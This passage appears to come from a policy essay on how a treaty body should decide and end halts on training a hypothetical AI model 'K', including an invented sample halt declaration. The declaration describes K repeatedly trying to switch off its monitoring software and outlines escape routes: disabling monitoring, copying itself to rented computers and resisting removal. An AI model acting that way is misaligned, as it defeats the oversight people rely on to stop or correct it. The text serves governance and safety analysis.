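A ladder lets cautious officials put off a decision at many points. Members who fear blame for a needless halt can always order another test, and the developer will readily suggest one. If each test takes a month, twelve clean results from the 40% test would take a year, but on the short estimate the body must start deciding about K within three months. The treaty should therefore set a deadline for each inquiry. If the evidence is still between the boundaries on that date, the body would apply the limit to the probability as it stands.

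Either side can also abuse repeated testing. An institute that wants a halt can keep testing a model until it fails. Even a harmless model has a 52% chance of failing at least one of seven independent tests with a 10% false-positive rate. A developer can keep testing until a dangerous model passes, then publish only that result. A model that fails each test 80% of the time has a 59% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. The body should register each test before anyone runs it and count every result.

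Clinical trials raise a related problem, because checking the data many times increases the chance of a false result. One common solution is to require very strong evidence to stop a trial early and less evidence later. That would be a poor rule for K, because only early action is sure to work.

The opposite failure is an emergency halt that never ends. Each renewal looks small, officials take little blame for caution, and the lack of evidence becomes the reason to continue. Amodei thought the calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned very little from the models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two would be valuable, since current models can show how alignment goes wrong. A halt should also be judged by what researchers can learn from the extra time. A body that wants to renew one should have to publish what they learned during the last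 period and what they expect to learn in the next.

Automatic expiry is meant to prevent an endless halt, but a developer could exploit it by refusing access for six months while its lawyers argued. The expiry period should therefore stop running while a developer withholds evidence, but continue if the institutes are causing the delay.

### A sample declaration

The following declaration and the details it adds to K's case are invented. It uses the 20% limit and the rules for ending a halt described above.

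> 1. We find that the probability of the danger described in paragraph 2 exceeds the treaty's limit of 20%. We estimate it at 40%. We do not find that the danger is more likely than not.
>
> 2. The danger is that, if training of K continues, within 18 months K or a model developed from it will reach a point after which people cannot stop or correct it, or can do so only at a cost above the treaty's limit.
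>
> 3. Before the audits we put this probability at 10%. Auditors then saw K try five times to switch off its monitoring software. We judge that a dangerous model is six times as likely as a harmless one to behave this way.
>
> 4. One of the five attempts may have been an ordinary fault. Without it, we would judge a dangerous model five times as likely to behave this way, and put the probability at 36%. With all five attempts counted, a starting probability below 4% would have brought the result under the limit.
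>
> 5. K could escape control by disabling its monitoring, copying itself to rented computers and resisting removal. Tests show that it can do the first two. Inspectors found that it can reach the necessary networks. Our estimate includes an allowance for routes we have not identified.
>
> 6. When this inquiry opened, we judged that, if the danger was real, there was a one-in-ten chance of passing the point of no return within six months. The halt will take effect in month 3. A halt decided at the next scheduled review would take effect in month 7.
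>
> 7. A pause at the next checkpoint would last one month, but the tests we need will take five. The developer has not shown that it could keep K's successors off outside networks.
>
> 8. The halt will delay two medical research projects by about six months. We know of no state outside the treaty that could finish a comparable model in that time.
>
> 9. The halt covers further training of K and of models developed from it. It does not cover models already in use.
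>
> 10. If we are right, researchers should find that K can tell monitoring software from other programs and attacks it on purpose. If they find otherwise, we will publish a lower estimate within two weeks.
>
> 11. The halt expires after six months. The developer may end it earlier by showing that the probability is below 5%. We may renew it once, if new work shows that the probability is still above 20%. Time during which the developer withholds evidence does not count toward the length of the halt.
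>
> 12. One institute dissents. It started from 2% and puts the probability at 11%. We publish its reasons, the test records and the code with this declaration, except for details that would help someone repeat the attacks.
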